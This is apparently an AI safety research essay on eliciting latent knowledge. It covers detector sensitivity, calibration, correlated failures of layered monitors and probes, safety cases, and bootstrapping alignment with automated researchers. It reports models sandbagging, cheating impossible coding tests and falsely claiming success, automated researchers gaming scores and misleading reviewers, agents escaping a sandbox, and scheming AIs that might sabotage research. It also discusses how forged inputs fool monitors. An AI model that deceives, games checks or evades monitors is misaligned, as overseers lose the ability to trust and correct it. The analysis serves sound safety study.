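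*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with models that use a secret fact but deny knowing it. White-box tools helped a smaller model guess the secret in most settings. Writing the first words of the target's answer for it, such as "My secret is:", usually worked better and succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations contain little evidence of it. This is another way many attempts can fail together. Auditors can reduce the risk by asking questions that the model cannot answer well without the hidden knowledge.

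All these audits used faults that researchers had planted, which may be unusually easy or hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that how well auditing tools work on a test model correlates with measures of the model's realism, but it does not establish that realism causes the difference. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether tools that describe activations in ordinary words could bring out latent knowledge or expose a silent fabrication. Every score improved early in the tools' training, but longer training made some scores worse.

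Empirical methods can be good enough for an audit when auditors use varied techniques and can confirm their leads. An auditor who suspects that a model is biased against regulation can ask it about regulation and read the answers. If the lead concerns a fact that nobody can check, it remains a suspicion. When an audit finds nothing, developers can rule out only the kinds of concealment that the auditors' techniques would probably have found.

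### Training

A method that supplies rewards may score 100,000 responses in a single training run, and nobody reads most of them. One wrong score has little effect, but if the method keeps making the same mistake, training amplifies it.

Cundy and Gleave's points (1 for the truth, 2 for an undetected lie, −1 for any flagged response) can show what this requires. Let $f$ be the share of truthful responses that it flags by mistake, and $s_k$ its sensitivity to lies of kind $k$. Telling the truth earns $1-2f$ on average, and lying in way $k$ earns $2-3s_k$, so honesty pays better when

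$$s_k > \frac{1+2f}{3}$$

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector has to catch just over 34% of each kind of lie that the model can find. A detector that catches 99% of lies overall would still not be reliable enough if it always missed one of those kinds.

The 34% figure depends on the point values, which are invented. If an undetected lie earned 10 points, the detector would have to catch 82% of each kind of lie. False alarms matter less, provided they are random. In the original example, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 10% increases the share of lies the detector must catch only from 34% to 40%. But if the detector consistently flags one kind of true statement, such as an admission of failure, training will teach the model to stop making it.

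This is a worst-case requirement, but a narrower one than the Alignment Research Center's. The method has to work for every kind of lie that this model can learn during this training, but it doesn't have to work for every way a model might work inside. Developers can measure $s_k$ only for the lies they know about. They can retrain the model from an earlier copy, but only if they discover that something went wrong.

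Empirical methods can be reliable enough when developers know which fault to look for and can check for it afterwards, such as a model opening a forbidden file. To rely on these methods for answers that nobody can check, developers would have to assume that the detector catches every fault the model could produce. Current experiments give little support for that assumption.

### Decision support and calibration

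In decision support, the method has one chance to answer a particular question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault tonight. The person asking can't easily check the answer, or they wouldn't need the method. They also need to know how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose sending a guard costs \$1,000 and would save a diamond worth \$1 million if a theft is under way. Sending the guard is worthwhile when the chance of a theft is above 0.1%. If the reporter gives 0.05% when the evidence supports 5%, the owner will wrongly decide not to send the guard, even though "probably safe" is correct either way.

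A method is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true:

$$\Pr(\text{true} \mid \text{the method gives probability } p) = p$$

If a detector gives a 90% chance that the diamond is there on each of 100 nights, the diamond should be there on about 90 of them. AUROC does not measure this. Dividing all of the detector's scores by ten leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged, but turns 90% into 9%.

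Taylor and colleagues' game is a small example using human judgement. The auditors estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging, first without training access and then with it.

| Model | Sandbagging? | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

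At first, the auditors gave four models a more than 90% chance of sandbagging, but only one of them was. The Brier score measures such errors by averaging the squared difference between each probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. The auditors scored 0.63 and then 0.45, whereas answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Five models are too few to measure calibration well, and the researchers think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence. Still, anyone acting on the first estimates would have released Cedar.

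Good calibration overall isn't enough. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a flawless fake on ten nights out of 1,000, a human simulator that gives a 99% chance every night that the diamond is there is perfectly calibrated, yet it misses every theft. The owner needs probabilities that are also right for the nights with flawless fakes, and nobody can check this without knowing which nights those were.

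In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether white-box tools help with particular questions about a model. An AI predictor received a transcript and a proposed change, and estimated the chance that the change would affect the model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after two variables were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

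Three kinds of white-box tool, all of which had helped in earlier audits, gave the predictor no advantage over reading the transcript. They sometimes supplied useful information, but sometimes misled the predictor or left out what mattered. The cause appeared explicitly in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the changes that made a difference. This is indirect evidence about latent knowledge, because predicting behaviour is different from finding out whether a diamond is in a vault. But it shows that a tool can give auditors useful leads without making answers to particular questions more reliable.

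### False alarms and human review

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of a million cases a day produces 10,000 false alarms a day. If each takes five minutes to review, reviewing a day's false alarms takes 833 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour days.

If 100 of the million cases are lies and the detector catches 80, reviewers find about one lie in every 126 alarms. After dismissing a hundred alarms in a row, they have good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and they may stop looking carefully. If they mistakenly dismiss half of the flagged lies, the detector and reviewers together catch 40% of all lies instead of 80%. A stricter threshold reduces the workload, but it can also greatly reduce sensitivity, as it did in AgentDecept.

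How much this matters depends on what the method is used for. Reviewers who read a random 100 alarms a day have about a 55% chance of seeing a real lie on any one day, and a better than 99% chance within a week. An audit only needs to establish that the model lies, so one real lie is enough if the reviewers can recognise it. But nearly all of the lies would get through, so people who relied on the model's answers would be little better off.

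How often a detector's alarms are right also depends on how common lies are. If a detector has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, its alarms are right 90% of the time when one case in ten is a lie, but less than 1% of the time when one case in 10,000 is. Calibrating it on a test set with many lies would therefore make its alarms look far too trustworthy in ordinary use if lies are much rarer there.

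### Low-stakes and high-stakes failures

Alignment researchers call a failure low-stakes if no single mistake does much harm, so that people can notice the damage as it builds up and correct the system in time. For example, an AI that runs a power plant might slightly overstate the plant's output. In a high-stakes failure, one act or a few in quick succession do irreversible damage, as when an AI copies itself to computers that its developers don't control. An AI that needed many small steps to escape would be a low-stakes problem until it came close to succeeding.

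The same detector can be adequate when harm is recoverable and far too unreliable when it is irreversible. If it has an independent 19% chance of catching each harmful act, about four get through on average before the first catch. At \$1,000 each, that costs roughly \$4,000, after which the developers can retrain the model. If the first act is irreversible, there is an 81% chance that the detector misses it and the harm is permanent.

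Small mistakes are low-stakes only if somebody eventually notices them. If an AI did subtly bad safety research for a year and every reviewer approved it, the harm would build up slowly, but nobody would stop it.

High-stakes decisions are usually rarer, so developers can tolerate a much higher rate of false alarms. If an AI proposes ten irreversible actions a year, a false-positive rate of 30% means about three unnecessary reviews. The SmartVault's predictor would let a reporter examine a plan before anyone carried it out, so even a method that often missed disasters could prevent some of them.

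For decision support, an empirical method can be reliable enough when similar decisions recur, mistakes are tolerable, and the true answers become known soon enough to keep its probabilities calibrated. It cannot yet justify an irreversible action whose safety nobody can check. Developers can reasonably stop such an action if the method raises an alarm, but they should not go ahead just because it raises none.

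## How much risk imperfect methods remove when combined

Developers can combine several methods instead of relying on one. A probe, a second model that reads the transcript and a set of behavioural tests may each miss many lies, but a lie goes undetected only if all of them miss it. If layer $i$ misses a bad case with probability $p_i$ and the misses are independent, the chance that all $k$ layers miss it is

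$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

Independence means that a case that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

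### Cases that are hard for every layer

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports new interest in it now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models how often separately written versions would fail on the same input. Its key idea is that some inputs are harder than others for every team.

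The model carries over to detectors. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a separately developed layer misses case $x$. For any one case the layers' misses are independent, so two layers both miss it with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all cases gives

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The product rule gives only the term $(E[\theta])^2$ and omits the variance of $\theta$, which is zero if every case is equally hard and positive otherwise. When cases differ in difficulty, two layers of this kind therefore do worse than the product rule predicts, even if their developers never communicated.

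Suppose a layer has a 5% chance of missing each of the easiest 90% of cases and a 60% chance of missing each of the rest. One layer misses 10.5% on average. Two layers both miss

$$0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 \approx 3.8\%$$

which is more than three times the 1.1% that the product rule predicts. More than half of the cases that get past one layer are hard ones, so another layer misses 36% of them instead of 10.5%. The last column of the table changes the example so that a tenth of the hard cases, or 1% of all cases, defeat every layer.

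| Layers | Product rule | Cases differ in difficulty | 1% of cases defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 10 | Less than 0.000001% | 0.06% | 1.05% |

If every case can be caught, enough layers will catch nearly all of them. In the last column, the miss rate never falls below 1%, however many layers the developer adds.

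Improving the layers can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies this trade-off in software, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions with more similar faults. If developers in the example tune every layer on the same benchmark until it catches all the easy cases, one layer misses 6% and two together miss 3.6%. The second layer then catches 40% of what the first misses, down from 64% before the tuning.

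The picture is much better if different layers find different cases hard. For layers $A$ and $B$, the formula becomes

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is negative when cases that are hard for one layer tend to be easy for the other. Suppose each layer still misses 60% of its hardest tenth of cases and 5% of the rest, but the two hard tenths don't overlap. Both layers then miss the same case 0.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for independent layers.

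These figures assume that an alarm from any layer is enough to flag a case, so false alarms accumulate. Three layers that each wrongly flag 1% of honest cases, independently, would together flag about 3%. Requiring alarms from two of the three would cut that to 0.03%. But in the example where cases differ in difficulty, it would also raise the miss rate from 2.2% to 7.1%, and the three layers would catch slightly fewer of the hard cases than a single layer would. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) combined a monitor based on a model's internal features with a hand-written grammatical rule. Its general principle is that acting on either alarm helps when the monitors miss different cases, and requiring both helps when their false alarms differ.

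### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The classic test of independence is an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million tests. If two versions each failed 1,000 of those tests and their failures were independent, we would expect both to fail on about one of the same tests.

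The follow-up paper *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually extremely reliable, but that more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model for this program at the 99% confidence level. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

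Redundancy can still help despite this result, because joint failures can be far more common than independence predicts and still much rarer than single failures. But the result undermines the analogy with spare parts. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that duplicate hardware helps because components wear out independently, and that the same conclusion does not immediately follow for design mistakes. A detector's blind spots come from its design and training data, so they are more like software faults than worn parts.

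Testing cannot easily justify the assumption of independence either. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify it when the required reliability is extremely high. If two layers each miss one case in 1,000 and are independent, both will miss the same case one time in a million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million tests without a joint miss. Those tests would measure the joint rate directly, so the developer would no longer need to assume independence.

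### Shared errors among AI monitors

Using different base models for AI monitors seems to provide less variety than one might hope. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, had 24 openly available models from nine families look for deliberate backdoors in computer programs, then compared the models' scores on the programs that contained one. The average correlation between two models' scores rose from 0.04 in the least skilled quarter of pairs to 0.29 in the most skilled quarter. Jha's explanation, which resembles Eckhardt and Lee's, is that some backdoors are easy for any competent monitor to find, so competent monitors rank them similarly, while weak monitors disagree because they make unrelated mistakes.

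At equal skill, pairs of monitors from different families caught no more backdoors than pairs from the same family, as far as Jha could measure. Better monitors gained less from being combined. But monitors can also agree because both are right, so a high correlation between their scores doesn't necessarily mean they often miss the same backdoors. Combining monitors can still help, as in an earlier experiment by Koran and colleagues that Jha cites. Those monitors shared one base model but had different prompts or fine-tuning, and 94.6% of the varied groups of five did better than a single call to a stronger model at about the same cost.

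Giving monitors different evidence may matter more than giving them different base models. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested four small language models that checked whether to approve payments. Each model served as three monitors, one reading the invoice e-mail, one the company's vendor record and one the vendor's website. Attackers could forge a record or plant a misleading note. Every attack that reliably got monitors to approve a fraud worked through one of these sources and fooled only the monitors that read it. Part of this follows from the design, since a monitor can't be fooled by a forged invoice it never reads. But a persuasive note that all the monitors read could also have got them to approve frauds, and no such note did so reliably. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon showed the same pattern in tests that Zanolini had not registered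 in advance.

The attackers also tried to get correct payments blocked. In these attacks, the small models often failed together across all three sources, because every monitor read the agent's note. Requiring approval from monitors that had read at least two different sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule gave equal protection against fraud but blocked 7.4%. Three models that read the same forged invoice therefore give little more protection than one, and the same would apply to three monitors that read the same false report from the vault.

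A probe reads activations instead of text, so its evidence differs from a text monitor's, but both can still struggle with the same cases. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on Gemini, a probe and a language model each missed 8.58% of short attacks. When attacks were disguised as stories, the probe missed 42.46% and the language model missed 20.65%. If both kinds of attack were equally common and the monitors' misses were independent within each kind, 4.8% of attacks would get past both monitors, compared with 3.7% from multiplying their average miss rates. That correlation is fairly mild, but the calculation ignores that some disguises are probably better than others, which would make it stronger.

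In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared probes with text monitors on AI agents that pursue a hidden side task. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts, each labelled by whether it contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. On one set of tasks, the strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the strongest text monitor that read only the agent's actions had 0.977. These scores are not enough to determine how well the two monitors would work together. If a probe misses 6% of lies and a text monitor misses 10%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 6%. It would be 0.6% if their misses were independent.

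Another of their tests gives a stronger reason to expect probes and text monitors to miss different cases. Two models denied having a particular hidden goal. One had been trained to have that goal and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor that read only the text had no basis for telling the lies from the truth. A probe caught 94% of the lies with a false-positive rate of 3%. Dingeto's experiments on concealed knowledge also support combining methods, since using a model's internals and output together gave the best results.

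Training can reduce this variety. When Wong and colleagues trained against one judge, the judges they had kept out of training lost accuracy too. Behavioural tests and text monitors share a different weakness. Both depend on the model doing or writing something that looks wrong, so neither will find anything if the model suspects a test and behaves well.

### When a probe decides what other monitors read

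Whether layers multiply their protection also depends on how developers connect them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends using probes as a first stage that takes little compute and selects conversations for more compute-intensive analysis. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring follows this pattern, with classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

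Suppose a probe catches 80% of violations and investigators recognise 90% of the violations they examine, regardless of whether the probe caught them. If the investigators examine everything, only 2% of violations get past both. If they examine only what the probe flags, the system catches 72% of violations and misses 28%, because both the probe and the investigators have to succeed. The investigators can then reduce false alarms, but they cannot catch violations the probe missed.

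If investigators also examined a random 5% of unflagged cases, the share caught would rise only to 72.9%. The main benefit would be an estimate of how often the probe misses something an investigator could recognise.

This kind of system can still work well on visible misconduct. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the activity from the July attack on Hugging Face with its new safeguards in place. The safeguards alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents originally broke into Hugging Face. The replay shows that the system would catch one serious attack early, but OpenAI already knew what had happened in that attack, and one known case does not provide a sensitivity to use in a product rule.

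### Crediting a probe in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries, and frontier AI developers have begun to adopt it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

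OpenAI's guidelines include live monitoring with high recall (sensitivity), according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection and says that the company evaluates at each stage whether they are sufficient in combination. It is right to judge the layers in combination, but doing so requires evidence about how they fail together.

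If the other safeguards miss a bad case with probability $\Pr(M)$, adding a probe reduces the risk to

$$\Pr(M) \times \Pr(\text{probe misses} \mid M)$$

The probe's contribution therefore depends on how well it does on the cases that everything else misses. Suppose a developer stages 1,000 lies. The text monitor misses 100 and the probe misses 100, with 40 in common. The probe catches 60 of the 100 lies that the monitor missed, so it cuts the remaining risk from 10% to 4%, a factor of 2.5. A developer who assumed that the two methods' misses were independent would instead apply the probe's 90% catch rate on all the lies and claim a tenfold reduction, to 1%. Even the 60% rate comes from only 100 lies, so the developer could be 95% confident only that the probe catches at least about 51% of the lies that the monitor misses, which would justify claiming little more than a twofold reduction.

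To credit the probe with that reduction, the developer would need to support several claims:

1. The 60% figure applies at the threshold used in practice, for a stated harm and a stated set of other safeguards.
2. The staged lies resemble the ones that the model would tell in use, including those that the developer's staff did not think of.
3. Training, and the choice of which model to keep, have not favoured lies that evade the probe.
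4. Someone acts on an alarm early enough to prevent the harm, and does not dismiss it as one more false positive.
5. Any fault that could disable the probe and the other safeguards together is rare enough to fit within the stated risk.

Careful experiments can support the first claim. Records of how the developer trained and selected the model can support the third, and drills can test the fourth. For concealed facts that nobody can check, the second claim has no direct evidence because of the validation gap, and the fifth depends on an argument about causes that people may not have discovered.

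The measurement also requires more staged lies as the other safeguards improve. If those safeguards miss 10% of staged lies, the developer needs about 1,000 lies to obtain 100 that get past them, and if they miss 0.1%, the developer needs about 100,000. Red-teamers can reduce the number by searching for lies that get past the other safeguards, but the lies they find may not be typical of those a model would tell.

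### Ordinary errors and flawless fakes

Combining probes and monitors should reduce many of the errors that researchers have found in them. A probe that averages over a million tokens can miss an attack that a language model would notice, while a probe can distinguish two identically worded denials that a text monitor can't. Even in the earlier example where 1% of cases defeat every layer, ten layers cut the miss rate from 10.9% to 1.05%. That tenfold reduction is worth having, even though it is far short of a thousandfold one.

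Dung and Mai examine how far the same reasoning applies to other alignment techniques by comparing seven techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization share almost all of their failure conditions. Debate's failure conditions mostly differ from those of representation engineering, which reads and alters features inside a model, so they think combining these two techniques could prevent nearly all the failures they considered. Both techniques would still depend on training generalising safely. Dung and Mai base the comparison on reasoning rather than experiments and call it highly exploratory.

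Combining methods offers unusually poor protection against the failure that worries ARC's researchers. A flawless fake in the vault fools the person watching the video, a human simulator, and a text monitor that reads a report based on the video. It may also fool a probe trained on human labels. These safeguards can all make the same mistake even if their architectures differ, so such a fake is close to a case with $\theta(x) = 1$.

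Training or a search over plans can also select for such cases, making them more common in use than in tests. The 1% in the example therefore depends on which cases arise as well as on the safeguards, so a developer who measured it on staged thefts could badly underestimate it.

Uncertainty about whether a shared failure exists has a similar effect. Suppose a developer's tests show that the combined safeguards miss 0.1% of lies, but the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that this model has learned a form of deception that none of them can detect. The overall chance of missing a lie is then

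$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 2.1\%$$

Halving the measured miss rate would lower the remaining risk by about 0.05 percentage points, while halving the chance of a shared blind spot would lower it by 1 point. Another probe trained on the same human labels would therefore help this developer little. A test that could expose human simulation, or a physical measurement that the AI cannot influence, would help more, even if it caught fewer ordinary lies.

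## Whether empirical methods need only last until AI can help

A blind spot shared by every safeguard would matter less if developers needed those safeguards for only a few years. Many researchers expect AI systems to help find better methods, in which case today's methods would only have to work on the systems that do the helping. This bootstrapping argument has four premises:

1. The first AI systems that can greatly speed up alignment research will be close to human level, not far above it.
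2. Empirical methods will work well enough on those systems for people to get honest research out of them.
3. People will be able to check that research.
4. The research will produce methods fit for stronger systems before anyone builds those systems.

The process could then repeat, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain the hope in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*: if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the older system may be able to do the extra research the newer one requires.

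### Who has made the argument

Christiano and colleagues describe optimists who want only a stopgap until weaker AI systems can solve alignment. None of the people they had spoken to thought both that ELK would be a real problem and that nobody would ever need to fix it.

OpenAI made this hope its strategy in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). It thought that a solution for arbitrarily capable AI was probably very hard to find, so it aimed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. Such a system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields. People could supervise it because, in OpenAI's view, evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance. In one OpenAI experiment, a model's critical comments helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries.

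OpenAI also noted that the plan would fail if even the least capable models that can help with alignment research are too dangerous to use without first being properly aligned.

A few days later, Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) described an imaginary company about to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. The company has between six months and two years before a less careful rival might do the same. One of its options is to use relatively safe AI systems to work out how to build stronger ones safely. Karnofsky also suggested having AI systems check one another. He thought much depended on whether capabilities would make big, fast jumps.

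Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains why this route looks better than relying on people alone. Aligning an AI that matches the best human researchers should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence. So if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also align the AI researcher, and then they would have its help. Even if they couldn't align a superintelligence unaided, they might be able to align the AI researcher. This is a good reason to prefer the route, but it doesn't show that people can align either system or that they would have enough time.

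### Human level in some fields only

Current models are much better than experts at some things and worse at others, whereas "near human level" suggests a system with roughly the abilities of a good researcher. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

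AI systems' role in research is growing quickly, by developers' own measures. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. In a post the same month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate.

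These figures support the premise that AI can be useful to researchers before it can do their whole job. But the argument doesn't apply well to a model that is exceptionally persuasive and only competent at research, because reviewers might find its conclusions convincing before those conclusions are reliable.

### Whether the helpers would do honest work

Bowkis and colleagues point out that the first AI in the chain must not be scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. According to Carlsmith, a scheming AI doing research could sabotage its work, or withhold good ideas and submit mediocre ones. Training on a correct demonstration worked against sandbagging in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, but an unsolved research problem has no correct demonstration to train on.

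Scheming may not arise in the models developers want to use, or developers may detect and prevent it. If neither happens, they could still try to get good research from a scheming model. Carlsmith finds this option quite scary because it would probably require very reliable checks on the research itself.

Models can also do dishonest work without a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' evaluations that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, which matters because automated research is likely to use teams.

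A probe or another elicitation method could be particularly useful here if it revealed whether a model believes its own results. This is narrower than eliciting everything a model knows, and researchers can partly test whether a method can do it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team use AI assistance to look for them. As with other planted faults, success would be good evidence only about the kinds of errors the first team planted.

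### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

The most direct test of AI-conducted alignment research so far is Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

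1. An agent reads a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, then chooses a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a chip for training AI.
5. A separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks and posts it for the other agents to read.

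The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time and training raised this to 88%, the method closed 80% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across benchmarks, which is zero if there is no improvement on any one of them.

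The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They closed 82% for deception, defined in the study as stating under pressure something the model knows to be false. For every kind of misbehaviour, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool for provoking bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

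Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven kinds of misbehaviour for which the researchers had submitted one. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Choosing the highest of that many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning method is.

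The experiment closest to the bootstrapping argument used a weaker model to train a stronger one. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model, and used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the two models were almost equally capable, with scores of 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 had also been optimizing the Petri score that the researchers reported, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

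### What the experiment did not check

Each benchmark covers a failure that people already knew how to recognise, so the results may not extend to eliciting latent knowledge. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, or whether the methods damage abilities other than mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. A retitled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops the word "reliably" and claims only that the methods largely preserve general capability.

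Other automated work has the same limit. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduces measured safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that its agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. That problem is more like eliciting latent knowledge than *A3*'s is, but people supplied the measure of success that the agents optimized.

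The agents mostly refined known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used one published approach. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge model rated sufficiently novel, the winning method for power seeking did much better in the Petri audit, but the one for sycophancy did worse. Refinement may be enough where an adequate technique exists, but researchers don't yet have one for eliciting latent knowledge that nobody can check.

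A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents disguised training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

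### When flawed research looks sound

Suppose an AI proposes a new reporter for the SmartVault. It supplies the code, the results of 300 staged thefts and a long argument that the reporter will also detect fakes that no human could recognise. Reviewers can run the code and repeat the staged thefts, but they have to judge the argument because they can't test the reporter on fakes they wouldn't recognise.

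If training rewarded the AI for research that reviewers approve, it has learned to produce research that they find convincing. That research may or may not be correct, just as a reporter trained on human labels may be a direct translator or a human simulator. Like the person watching the vault's video, the reviewers may be unable to tell whether what looks right to them is right, so the original problem recurs when they judge the AI's research.

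Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI is scheming. Alignment research includes many tasks without clear standards of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much evidence an honesty test provides about a more capable model. The AI errors that survive training and review will tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing. An AI may also make errors that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

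Producing more research does not solve this. Suppose 100 proposed elicitation methods all pass the tests with known answers, but only 10 would work on cases that nobody can check. Suppose also that reviewers accept those 10 and some of the other 90.

| Methods proposed | Bad methods the reviewers reject | Good methods accepted | Bad methods accepted | Share of accepted methods that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
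| 100 | 90% | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 100 | 450 | 18% |

Using AI to generate ten times as many proposals does not by itself change the share of accepted proposals that are good. That share falls if AI-written arguments are more persuasive or if reviewers have to hurry through them.

Individually sound papers can also add up to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Anyone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident that the model is safe. Small risks also accumulate, because each generation of AI supplies the evidence for trusting the next. If each of ten handovers from one generation to the next has an independent 3% chance of a serious error that nobody notices, the chance of at least one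 such error is $1-0.97^{10}$, or about 26%.

### Dividing the research into checkable parts

One reply is that people can divide a research project into questions small enough to check, or have two AI systems debate a claim until their disagreement narrows to one point that a person can settle. This should help with much research. A reviewer who can't assess a 200-page argument can still confirm that an experiment ran as described, that a proof is valid and that a graph matches its data.

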